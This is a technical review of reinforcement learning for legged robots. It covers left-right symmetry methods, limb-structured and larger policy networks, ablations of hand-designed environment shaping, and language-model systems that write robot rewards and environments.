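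Al-Hafez and colleagues used this method to train coupled oscillators on HalfCheetah and Ant, together with the network that reads their output. The policy received no observations, so it could not react to anything the robot did. Both robots learned simple locomotion, but they are forgiving bodies, since HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls and Ant stands on four legs. The researchers wanted to show that their method can train any built-in dynamics, and they conclude that "plain oscillators do not constitute a very good inductive bias". They write that better results would need a dynamical model that also takes the robot's state into account.

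### Four ways to impose left-right symmetry

A robot with matching left and right sides can perform every skill in two mirrored ways, and a network without built-in symmetry has to learn both. According to *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot that explores one of them too little ends up limping.

To use the symmetry, the designer first writes a function $M_s$ that mirrors an observation and a function $M_a$ that mirrors an action. Both swap the left and right joints and flip some signs. In a mirror, a robot that drifts left drifts right, so sideways velocity changes sign while forward velocity doesn't. Rotation behaves differently: turning and sideways rolling change sign, but pitching forward doesn't. A policy $\pi$ is symmetric if

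$$\pi(M_s(s)) = M_a(\pi(s))$$

for every state $s$. Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, compared four ways of getting there:

- Mirrored data. The program adds a mirrored copy of every recorded step, with the same reward.
- A mirror loss. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus a penalty, $w\sum_t \lVert \pi(s_t) - M_a(\pi(M_s(s_t)))\rVert^2$, for differences between the action and its mirrored counterpart.
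- Phase mirroring. The network controls only the first half of each stride. In the second half, the program mirrors the observation, asks the network for an action and mirrors the answer.
- A symmetric network. One inner network $f$ computes the action for the left side as $f(s, M_s(s))$ and for the right side as $f(M_s(s), s)$.

Suppose $f$ in the symmetric network returns 0.3 for the left knee and −0.1 for the right. Mirroring the state swaps the two inputs of $f$, so the left knee gets −0.1 and the right gets 0.3. The outputs swap like this for any weights. The other methods encourage symmetry but don't guarantee it.

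Each method has a drawback. Mirrored actions can violate PPO's assumption that its data come from the current policy, because that policy might never have chosen them. The mirror loss adds a weight to tune, although results were not very sensitive to it. Phase mirroring fixes the length of a stride in advance. A symmetric network loses its symmetry if its left and right inputs are rescaled with different statistics.

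Abdolhosseini and colleagues trained PPO policies on four tasks, with five runs each. The tasks were PyBullet's Walker2D; a 21-joint walker heading for targets; the same walker on stepping blocks; and a simulation of the two-legged robot Cassie copying a reference walk. To measure symmetry, they plotted each joint's speed against its angle over a stride and computed the average distance between the left and right curves. A distance of zero means that the two sides move identically.

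| Method | Walker2D | 3D walker | Stepping blocks | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 2.16 | Never walked | 0.49 |
| Mirrored data | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mirror loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Phase mirroring | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Every method made the gait more symmetric by this measure, but none was best everywhere. The methods sometimes ranked differently on a second measure, which compares the total torque in each leg, and on Cassie the mirror loss scored worse than using no symmetry method. Abdolhosseini and colleagues consider the second measure less reliable because it can't distinguish a strong hip from a strong knee.

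Symmetry methods were expected to speed up learning, perhaps by a factor of two, but they didn't do so consistently. On the 3D walker, the policy without any symmetry method ended with a higher return than all the others. On the stepping blocks, the policy without one failed in all five runs and often stopped before taking a step. Phase mirroring clearly helped on Cassie, where the reference motion was symmetric, but learned slowly on tasks without a reference motion. Symmetry methods therefore seem to help learning when the reward favors symmetric motion or when the task is too hard to solve otherwise.

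A second symmetric network, which shared weights within each layer, learned Walker2D much better than the first and better than every other method, although the two symmetric networks satisfy the same equation. Making the value network symmetric as well as the policy also helped.

### When symmetry gets in the way

If a robot stands in a perfectly symmetric pose, a symmetric policy must command the same action on both sides. The next pose is then symmetric too, so neither foot can step first and the robot can only hop. Abdolhosseini and colleagues worked around this by adding random noise to the starting joint angles, which usually prevented hopping. Phase mirroring avoids the problem because the clock determines which leg leads.

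A symmetric policy also doesn't guarantee a symmetric gait. A galloping animal leads with one foot, but its policy is still symmetric if it would lead with the other foot from the mirrored state.

### How later robots use symmetry

The mirror loss comes from *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018), which explains it with the example of a person facing a mirror, whose reflection reaches with its left hand when she reaches with her right. The loss gives a signal at every time step, whereas a reward for a symmetric gait can only be computed after a full stride. But Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that without a curriculum, the loss brought no significant improvement in that work and made learning worse for the humanoid.

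*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) compares mirrored data with the mirror loss on newer tasks, from a four-legged robot climbing boxes to a robot hand moving objects. It gives a theoretical justification for using mirrored data with PPO, and reports faster convergence and better behaviour from it. Several robots have since used the method:

- In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), mirrored data raised the average reward for diagonal gaits from 4.57 to 6.55. Without it, the robot's paths to the left and right didn't match.
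- *PhoneBot* (2026), about a humanoid that uses a smartphone as its computer, reports earlier learning and a higher final return. Without mirroring, some random seeds produced a robot that lifted its feet and others one that dragged them.
- The four-legged robot in *GeCCo* (2025) uses mirrorings around three axes, since its front and back also roughly match.

STRIDE's humanoids also learned to walk sooner with mirrored data. These results are more favourable than those from 2019. The later robots mostly had harder tasks or many commands to follow, which is consistent with the earlier pattern of failure on the stepping blocks.

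Training on mirrored data adds a lot of computation when the robot has a camera, because the program would have to process every image twice. In *SSR*, the network that compresses the images has a symmetric structure, and its output has a left half and a right half. Mirroring an image swaps these halves, so the program can swap them itself instead of processing the mirrored image.

Symmetry can also go into the reward. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, use a plain network and penalise differences in joint angles between legs that should move together, such as diagonal pairs in a trot. They also run each leg's clock backwards when the robot is commanded to walk backwards. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) argues for a symmetric network instead of symmetry rewards, losses or mirrored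 data, because these yield only approximate symmetry.

### A network wired like the robot

A plain network mixes the left ankle's angle with the right shoulder's in its first layer. A limb-structured network instead passes information along the body. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*, built one for the Unitree Go2 and combined it with left-right symmetry:

1. Each joint becomes a node that holds its own angle, velocity and previous action. Matching joints on the left and right share the same weights, with sign flips where the mirror requires them.
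2. The trunk becomes two nodes, one with its measurements and the other with the mirrored version. If the robot drifts left at 0.2 metres per second, the pair holds 0.2 and −0.2. Mirroring the robot just swaps them.
3. In each layer, every node adds up what its neighbours send and updates its own numbers. News from a foot reaches the trunk by way of the knee and the hip.
4. Each joint's node outputs that joint's action.

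The value network has the same structure but outputs a single number. This number is the same for a state and its mirror image because the network combines each left-right pair of nodes through their sum, absolute difference and squared difference.

Wei and colleagues trained the Go2 with PPO and disabled one randomly chosen motor in 30% of episodes. The policy had to infer the fault from the last 0.6 seconds of observations. They then tested the robot on walking a figure of eight with all motors working, and on walking forward with each of the 12 motors disabled in turn. They trained each method with five seeds. The table leaves out seeds whose robots all fell almost immediately in the figure-of-eight test.

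| Network | Seeds kept | Speed error, figure of eight (m/s) | Return with a hip motor disabled | Parameters | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 of 5 | 0.084 | 4.8 | 2.1 million | 3.0 |
| Plain, mirrored data | 5 of 5 | 0.077 | 7.9 | 2.1 million | 3.4 |
| Symmetric, no limb structure | 2 of 5 | 0.086 | 4.6 | 1.1 million | 3.5 |
| Limbs, all four legs interchangeable | 5 of 5 | 0.089 | 5.9 | 0.9 million | 7.8 |
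| Limbs and left-right symmetry | 5 of 5 | 0.061 | 9.4 | 0.7 million | 6.0 |

The combined network did best with about a third of the plain network's parameters. A nearly correct bias can hurt performance, as in the network that treats all four legs as interchangeable. Front and hind legs do different jobs, and a left hip that swings outwards turns the opposite way from a right one. When Wei and colleagues added mirrored data to this network, its speed error rose to 0.293, presumably because the data conflicted with the network's wiring.

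Mirrored data alone closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain network and the best result for hip and thigh failures, but less than 40% of the gap for calf failures and for speed error. It will still be the better choice for many teams, because it needs no new network and adds only about 12% to the training time, while the limb network doubles it.

The gap was smaller on the real Go2, where the combined network's speed error was 0.211 metres per second, compared with 0.222 for the plain network, though its turning error was a third lower. In a test with a disabled calf motor, the combined network followed the command much better than the other methods, but Wei and colleagues ran two trials per method and reported only the one in which the robot stayed up longer.

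A Go2 trained only on commands to move or turn to one side handled the other side equally well. The network's built-in symmetry guarantees the right kind of action there, so this result confirms that the network works as designed but doesn't show that it generalises more broadly.

For the 29-joint G1 robot, training switched to a fast version of SAC. In simulation, the combined network's reward was 0.159 per step and the plain network's was 0.154. On the real robot at 0.7 metres per second, the combined network's speed error was 0.146 and the plain network's was 0.185.

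### SimBa: a structure for larger networks

In image and language processing, larger networks usually do better. In reinforcement learning they have often done worse. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, enlarged the plain networks of a SAC agent from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, its scores on three humanoid tasks fell. With a different structure, called SimBa, scores kept rising over the same range. The structure has nothing to do with legs or symmetry. An observation passes through it as follows:

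1. Input normalisation. For each input, the network tracks the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of all values so far, and replaces the value $o$ with $(o - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a joint's angle typically varies by 0.2 radians and its velocity by 5 radians per second, readings of 0.4 and 10 both become 2.
2. A linear layer turns the normalised inputs into a longer list of numbers, $x$.
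3. Residual blocks. Each block computes $x + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$. Layer normalisation rescales the list so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. The MLP is a small plain network, and the block adds its output to the unchanged $x$.
4. A final layer normalisation keeps the numbers at a steady scale before the last layer turns them into an action or a value estimate.

Because of the addition in step 3, each block only has to learn a correction to its input. If the MLPs output zero, the input passes through all the blocks unchanged, and nothing nonlinear happens between the first layer and the final normalisation.

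Input normalisation is common, but its timing matters for an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Many programs normalise each observation when it arrives and store the result. Because the normalisation statistics change during training, the same observation is stored with different values at different times. SimBa stores the raw observations and normalises them just before passing them to the network. Of six alternatives tested, only normalising with fixed statistics computed in advance from an expert's data performed as well as SimBa's method.

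Lee and colleagues tested the structure in three otherwise unchanged algorithms on the Humanoid and Dog tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, where the highest possible return is 1,000. Replacing the plain networks with SimBa raised the average return by 570 points for SAC and by 480 for DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. For TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model, they replaced only the observation encoder, keeping its size the same, and the return rose by 170 points. On 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat most of the leading methods in less computing time. TD-MPC2 did better on HumanoidBench but used 2.5 times the computation.

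For SAC, adding only residual links to the plain network improved performance by 50 points and adding only layer normalisation by 150, while adding all the components improved it by about 550. The components evidently depend on each other, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated each one's contribution.

### Measuring a preference for simple functions

Lee and colleagues explain these gains by simplicity bias, a network's tendency to settle on smooth functions over intricate ones. They measure it before any training:

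1. Give the network random weights and feed it a grid of 90,000 two-dimensional inputs.
2. Treat the outputs as a grey image and split it into waves of different frequencies $k$, each with a strength $\tilde f(k)$.
3. Compute the average frequency, weighted by strength, $c = \sum_k k\,\tilde f(k) \,/ \sum_k \tilde f(k)$.
4. Average $1/c$ over 100 random sets of weights. A higher score means simpler functions.

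Suppose one network's image has strengths of 8, 1 and 1 at frequencies 1, 2 and 10. Its average frequency is 2 and its score is 0.5. Another network's image, with strengths of 2, 1 and 7 at the same frequencies, has an average frequency of 7.4 and a score of about 0.14.

Structures with higher simplicity scores also got higher returns and gained more from extra parameters. The link is suggestive, but it is based on only a handful of structures, and the scores come from untrained networks with two inputs, while a humanoid has dozens or more. It also depends on networks that start simple staying simple through training, which the cited evidence supports mainly outside reinforcement learning. Layer normalisation could raise returns for another reason, such as keeping value estimates from growing out of control, and happen to raise the simplicity score too.

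Most of the gains came from enlarging the critic, the network that estimates values, and widening it helped more than deepening it. Enlarging the actor, the network that chooses actions, tended to lower returns. The benefit of a larger critic grew with the number of inputs.

### A thousand layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, got large gains from depth with a different learning algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach, and no shaped reward. The critic learns by classification, picking out the state that followed a given state and action later in the same episode from among states from other episodes. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the goal.

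Their network stacks blocks of four layers, each made up of a linear step, layer normalisation and the Swish activation, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. A residual link adds each block's input to its output. According to Wang and colleagues, stable training at this depth requires residual links, layer normalisation and Swish together. A signal passing back through hundreds of layers is multiplied repeatedly, as it is when passing back through hundreds of time steps, and residual links give it a path that avoids this. Layer normalisation keeps the values in range. Swish is smooth and still passes a signal for negative inputs, where a unit with the more common ReLU activation outputs zero and stops learning.

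The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the score by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes with the Ant, and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. The fiftyfold gain means that the 4-layer agent spent at most 20 steps near the goal. Scores often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze blocked by a wall, an agent with 64 layers couldn't get past, but one with 256 learned to vault over it. The largest networks had 1,024 layers in the critic but only 512 in the actor, because deeper actors became unstable.

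Deepening a network also adds fewer parameters than widening it, because the parameter count grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. A network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million parameters, compared with 35 million for one with 4 layers of 2,048. On all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat the widest 4-layer network.

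One experiment tested why depth helped by having a deep and a shallow network learn from experience collected by the same agent. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deep network therefore helps by exploring more widely and by making better use of what it finds. Depth helped little in training on a fixed set of recorded data, which fits this explanation.

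The learning algorithm also mattered. On the same tasks, SAC and TD3 stopped improving at 4 layers, and deeper networks performed the same or worse.

### Enlarging each part separately

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at where larger networks reduce performance. They used MR.Q, the general-purpose algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, because it trains its three parts in different ways. An encoder learns to predict what happens next, a critic learns values by bootstrapping, and an actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. They built six network types from different combinations of activation function, layer normalisation and residual links, and trained them with eight seeds on the suite's running tasks for a humanoid and a dog.

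- The encoder failed without layer normalisation. With normalisation, residual links and a smoother activation than ReLU, it kept improving as it grew, with ordinary training.
- Large critics got worse in most cases, even with the best structure. They did better if the program removed 60% of the connections and kept revising which ones remained, dropping the weakest and adding new ones where the error signal was strongest.
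- The actor scaled best with 60% of its connections removed at random before training and the rest left in place.

With these settings, Ma and colleagues trained networks of up to 362 million parameters, over 20 times the largest in Lee and colleagues' first scaling test. Their results qualify that earlier work, because good structure alone did not let a critic trained by bootstrapping grow indefinitely, and an actor could benefit from size if it was sparse. The critic that Wang and colleagues scaled to 1,024 layers was trained by classification, without bootstrapping, so the learning target may be what limits the size of ordinary critics.

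### Small networks and claims about environments

Reda and colleagues tested eight environment choices using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Lee and colleagues later gained hundreds of points on a 1,000-point scale by changing only the network. Some findings about environment design may therefore be specific to small networks.

Changing the policy network can't fix every problem. If a program treats a time-out as a fall, the network receives contradictory targets for the same observation, and no network can satisfy both. A policy without memory can't detect the floor's friction, however large it is. A torque limit rules out the same gaits for every network.

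Choices that mainly help the learner are less certain to matter with a larger network. Reda and colleagues' Humanoid learned faster with the redundant joint positions, but a larger network might compute them well enough from the joint angles. The network probably matters less for Hopper and Walker2D, since Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found the largest gains on bodies with many inputs, and Walker2D has only 22.

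Real walking robots mostly still run small networks. *GeCCo* and Ding and colleagues both use layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which comes to about 190,000 parameters for a robot with 48 inputs and 12 joints. One reason may be that a network that learns more from each sample helps less when samples are plentiful. Ding and colleagues trained on 2.46 billion samples with PPO, while Lee and colleagues' results on the humanoid and dog come from a million steps with algorithms that reuse data. Lee and colleagues' test with PPO was on a video game.

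Limited computing power on the robot only partly explains the use of small networks, because the critic doesn't run there. The critic is needed just for training, and Lee and colleagues found it was the part worth enlarging. Wei and colleagues' Go2 results also suggest that the critic's design matters. Replacing only the plain critic with their structured one raised the average return under motor failures from 5.6 to 6.8. Replacing only the actor raised it to 8.1, and replacing both raised it to 8.5.

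None of these studies varied the network and the environment together, so it isn't known which environment choices would still matter with a better network. The survival bonus would be a good test case. Without it, Reda and colleagues' Walker2D fell forward instead of walking, which looked like a fault in the reward. Wang and colleagues' humanoid also threw itself forward with a 4-layer network but walked with 16 layers under the same conditions.

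## Robot benchmarks with the hand design removed

The designers of a robot benchmark choose its rewards, observations, actions and the conditions for ending an episode. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, undid these choices one at a time in three standard tasks and measured the remaining performance. They argue that shaping environments by hand is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on more robot tasks, and that researchers should concentrate on automating it. They point out that plain networks and off-the-shelf algorithms with default settings get good results on IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks.

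### Modelling and shaping

To teach a robot to unload a dishwasher in simulation, a designer first imports the robot and the objects and places them in typical positions. Park and colleagues call this modelling. Nobody can describe every possible dishwasher, so the designer builds a few samples. Shaping covers the changes the designer then makes so that a policy can learn the task, such as making the reward denser, changing the observations or ending failed episodes early.

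Some of the samples serve as reference environments, $\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}}$, which guide the shaping. The designer sets others aside as test environments, $\mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}$. A shaping function $f$ turns the reference environments into the ones where the policy trains. Finding good shaping is then an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{f}\; J(\pi^*;\, \mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi;\, f(\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}})).$$

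The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find the best policy in the shaped environment. The outer problem is to find the shaping whose policy does best in the test environment, which has no shaping. A Walker2D that stands still and collects a large survival bonus does well in the inner problem and badly in the outer one. People usually solve the outer problem by hand, by training a policy, watching it, changing the environment and training again.

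Modelling and shaping aren't always easy to tell apart. A designer might vary the starting positions of the dishes because real dishwashers are loaded untidily, or because variety helps the policy explore.

### Removing one choice at a time

The three tasks come from IsaacGymEnvs. In AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object towards a goal orientation. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot runs forward, and in Anymal, a four-legged robot follows velocity commands. Park and colleagues defined an unshaped version of each choice:

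- Reward: only the true objective, with no terms added to help learning.
- Actions: the network's outputs go straight to the motors as torques, with no scaling and no PD controller.
- Observations: the entire raw state of the simulator.
- Endings: a time limit and nothing else.
- Starting state and goal: one fixed state and one fixed goal.

Policies were trained with one choice unshaped and the rest as the benchmark's designers had left them. Every policy was then tested in an environment with all shaping removed, so it couldn't score well just because its training reward was generous. Each policy presumably kept its own inputs and outputs in the test, since a network trained on selected measurements can't take the raw state as input. Higher scores are better, including for Anymal, whose scores are negative.

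| Choice removed | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | (no goals) | −2,516 |

On the Humanoid task, the agent kept 69% of its score without the shaped reward but scored nothing with raw observations. Most attempts to automate shaping have dealt with rewards, which mattered much less in this task than the observations, the actions and the rule for ending an episode.

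Humanoid scored 67 with raw torques. Its shaped actions were already torques, multiplied by a scale. Without the scale, an output of 1 commands 1 newton-metre, which is probably too weak to hold the body up. This result is therefore closer to the experiments with low torque limits than to a comparison between torques and target angles. Anymal's shaped actions were target angles, so switching to raw torques changes both the type of command and the scale.

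Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks. Their table supports this for AllegroHand and Humanoid, but Anymal scored −45 with early termination and −43 without it. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

Some removals helped. AllegroHand scored 3.6 times as high when it trained on a single goal. If the unshaped test also has a single goal, that policy practised what the test measures, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on other goals. Training from a single starting state reduced AllegroHand's score to zero, although it should have had the same advantage. Varied starting states apparently helped the hand learn the task at all, besides any benefit for robustness.

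### Why tuning one part at a time gets stuck

To see how the choices interact, Park and colleagues either turned off each of six kinds of shaping or set it to the human design, which gives 64 possible versions of a task. They scored the versions in the unshaped test and searched them by changing one kind of shaping at a time. They picked the best observations, kept those while picking the best actions, then kept both while picking the reward, and repeated the process until no single change helped.

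In all three tasks, this search could stop at a version worse than the best one. The versions where it could stop differed in at least two switches and sometimes four, so moving between them means changing several switches at once.

Early termination and a survival bonus can trap a search in this way. For the clumsy humanoid whose penalties outweigh its other rewards, the best policy under early termination alone is to fall at once. A survival bonus alone has no effect, since every policy collects it until time runs out. With both, the humanoid earns more reward by staying up. A search that tests one change at a time never tries them together, because early termination looks harmful alone and the bonus looks useless.

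Luck in training can also make a version look better than its neighbours, so some of these dead ends may not be real. But the result affects how to read experiments that change one choice at a time, like those of Reda and colleagues. A choice that made no difference at the benchmark's defaults might matter when combined with other settings.

### GPT-4 as the designer

Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write reward functions as code. It trains a policy with each one and gives the model statistics from training before the next round. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that language models write for robots, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments.

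Observations and actions are also defined in code, so Park and colleagues used Eureka to design them too. For each row of the table below, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates for the Anymal task in each of five rounds, and the prompt for each new round included the best candidate so far. The score is $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the robot's velocity and the commanded velocity, so a perfect score is 1.

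| Parts designed by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| None (human design) | 0.973 |
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| All three | No working code |

GPT-4 matched the human design for any single part only when humans had designed all the others. The human combination of reward and observations scores 0.973, so a good combination exists, but the search did not find one in 80 attempts. Joint search is harder because both parts must work at once. If one candidate in ten works for each part, only about one pair in a hundred works, and a low score doesn't show which part is at fault.

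### Automated design in 2026

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had the language model Claude run the experiments for a four-legged robot learning to follow velocity commands on rough ground. A person chose the broad topics, and Claude edited the rewards and terrain, started and stopped training runs on four graphics cards, and decided what to try next. Over more than 70 experiments, the best velocity error fell from 0.38 to 0.263, and the best policy stayed up until the time limit in 97% of episodes.

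The agent encountered the kind of interaction that Park and colleagues describe. When it gave the penalties for wrong trunk height and for tilting a weight of −10 each and also penalized contact forces strongly, the robot fell immediately in every episode. Several rounds later, the best configuration included the same weights on height and tilt, but with larger rewards for following the command and a contact penalty a tenth as strong.

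Raising the weights on velocity tracking gave the highest total reward of the study, 174, but worsened the velocity error to 0.282. The agent compared errors instead of rewards, so it did not mistake this for an improvement. It also changed the task by removing boxes and stairs, which kept freezing the simulator, so the final error applies to smoother ground.

Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that the agent searched the options thoroughly and reached a local optimum. But the values they list for five settings allow 1,008 combinations, and the agent mostly varied one setting at a time. The study also didn't compare the agent with a human researcher working on the same problem.

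Such searches spend most of their compute training a policy for every candidate. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a humanoid controller trained once, on recordings of people handling objects. The controller takes a list of numbers as input, which determines its behavior. To get this input for a new reward, the program computes the reward in a large stored set of situations, then averages the controller's internal descriptions of those situations, giving more weight to the ones with high rewards. Testing a reward then takes only a batch of simulated trials.

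Each reward is a short program with several stages, such as reaching a box and then lifting it. Each stage has its own reward terms and a condition for moving on. A language model revises the stages and terms, and a numerical optimiser tunes the weights and thresholds. The table gives average success over eight kinds of task, including carrying, tipping over and pushing objects.

| Reward program | Success |
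|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% |
| Written by a person, then tuned | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% |
| Language model's first attempt, then tuned | 34.6% |
| Revised and tuned over several rounds | 86.5% |

Tuning added only 2.4 points to the language model's first attempt, but removing it from the full search lowered the score by 35 points. A program with the right stages can score poorly until its weights are tuned, though tuning can't fix the wrong stages. The human-written program was never revised, so the table doesn't show how well people would do if they could also watch the robot and try again.

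Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had a language model design rewards and observations together, a task at which GPT-4 had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 candidates per task, and PPO trained policies on each with three seeds. The program kept an archive of good candidates that differed in the number of inputs and the complexity of the reward, so that the search didn't keep refining a single design.

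The best designs from searching for observations and rewards together succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on three grid-world puzzles of rising difficulty, 48% at keeping a Unitree Go1 in place despite pushes, and 45% at making a robot arm follow a moving target. Searching only for rewards gave 1% on the hardest puzzle but 70% on the arm, well above the joint search. Searching only for observations gave 0% on the arm. Without feedback between attempts, 30 independent samples from the same model averaged 0.8% on the hardest puzzle.

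Joint search is therefore possible in 2026, but it isn't reliable. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search on the hardest puzzle with five seeds, two searches found good designs and three never got above 10%. On the two robot tasks, scores fell when they retrained the winning designs, from 55% to 48% for the Go1 and from 67% to 45% for the arm. One likely reason is that the best of 30 noisy scores is often a lucky one.

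Other systems handle the interactions by fixing an order of work. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write the whole learning problem from a sentence such as "make the humanoid walk forward without falling". They define the objective first, then the variables and constraints, and finally the states, actions and reward, with checks along the way. With GPT-5.2, the system produced a successful policy in 90% of attempts for a simulated Ant, and in 40% each for a humanoid and an arm lifting an object. When the agents wrote the parts in parallel, success at lifting fell to zero, although the code still ran in 90% of attempts. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used Sonnet 4.6 to write Ant and humanoid environments that ran in 90% of attempts, but none produced a successful policy.

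*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also builds the task in stages, with an automatic test after each. On four tasks for robot arms and hands in the Isaac Lab simulator, its policies succeeded 88.5% to 100% of the time. Eureka, with the same language model, observations and actions, scored zero on two of the four and over 93% on the others. HARBOR's agents could watch the robot's behaviour and had a library of templates and advice written by people, so some of the hand design had moved into the library. On a simpler task, removing the library cut the success rate of the reward-writing stage from nine attempts in ten to two in ten.

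Language models have also improved quickly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system that writes and debugs control programs for robot arms. The system succeeded 62% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 96% to 99% with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may also improve the results for environment design, since several of those studies used older models.

### When the test itself is wrong

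Every search of this kind needs a score for the outer problem, which Park and colleagues assume is already defined. In the comparison of reward-writing methods where people judged high-scoring humanoids unnatural, people's ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A better search for humanoid rewards can therefore find more ways to score well without doing the task. *RDA* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to check the trained robot's behavior and correct the reward. It matched or exceeded the success rates of human-written and Eureka rewards and followed the instructions more closely. But it still needs a full training run for each candidate, and it struggles when the reward for an early step conflicts with the reward for a later one.

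A simulated test can also miss failures on the real robot. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a reward that Eureka found without randomised physics left a real Go1 standing still. A later version of the system also chose the randomisation ranges, and its best policy reached 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human design.

### Is shaping the main bottleneck?

The ablations show that PPO depends heavily on shaping in these three tasks. Some coding agents wrote environments that ran but in which the robot learned nothing, which also suggests this dependence. But the designers had shaped the benchmarks until an algorithm like PPO worked, so removing the shaping mostly measures how much PPO needs it. Lee and colleagues got gains by changing only the network, which suggests that better learners could do without some of the shaping. Park and colleagues also infer the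 bottleneck from common practice, without measuring how engineers spend their time.

Algorithms are hard to compare if every team shapes its own environment, because a better score may come from the shaping. *NFQ2.0* (2025) gives a simple example with CartPole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a cost function that guided it towards the goal, the learner found good policies by episode 70. Without that guidance, learning was much slower on average and varied more between runs. Two algorithms tested with different cost functions would in effect be solving different problems.

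Park and colleagues' proposal partly answers this objection. They would fix an unshaped test environment for everyone, let each method reshape its own training environment, and count all the resources needed to get a working policy. This would allow whole methods to be compared, but isolating the algorithm's effect would still require a shared training environment. Unshaped tasks can also be too hard to be useful for ranking methods, as when three of the six removals reduced AllegroHand's score to zero. Benchmarks with fixed shaping remain useful for comparing algorithms, provided the shaping doesn't favour one of them.

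### Settings made for PPO

Sabatini and colleagues found two features of Isaac Lab that hindered SAC but did little harm to PPO, which shows how shaping can favour one algorithm.

The declared range of actions affects SAC more than PPO. PPO usually ignores it, whereas SAC scales its random early actions to fill it. For example, if a joint can move 1 radian either way from its standing angle and the environment multiplies actions by 0.25, the useful range of actions is −4 to 4. If the environment instead declares a range of −100 to 100, SAC's early actions can set target angles up to 25 radians from the standing angle. Sabatini and colleagues computed the range from each joint's limits and started with much less noise, which kept early actions near the standing pose.

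The other feature is that when an episode times out, the software restarts the robot and passes on only the first observation of the new episode. PPO can work with an approximate value for the old episode because it uses its data once and discards them. SAC reuses stored experience with newer value estimates, so it needs the last observation before the restart. Sabatini and colleagues changed the software to supply it.

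The rewards written for PPO mattered less, since SAC matched PPO with them and beat it on the humanoids. But SAC took longer to train and varied more between seeds, and the G1 sometimes earned a high return with an unnatural gait, so a reward that produces good movement with PPO may not do so with SAC. Sabatini and colleagues also gave SAC larger networks and a lower discount factor than PPO, and they changed one setting for the two humanoids. Their main comparison includes all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much of SAC's earlier deficit came from the environment.

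HARBOR's experiments point to a similar problem with algorithms' default settings. Its agents tuned PPO, SAC and TD3 on 12 combinations of algorithm and task, allowing up to twice the default training time, and matched or beat the defaults on 11. SAC had failed with its default settings on two tasks in which a pair of robot hands opens or closes a door, but it learned both after tuning.

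## A humanoid copying human motion: what the policy needs to observe

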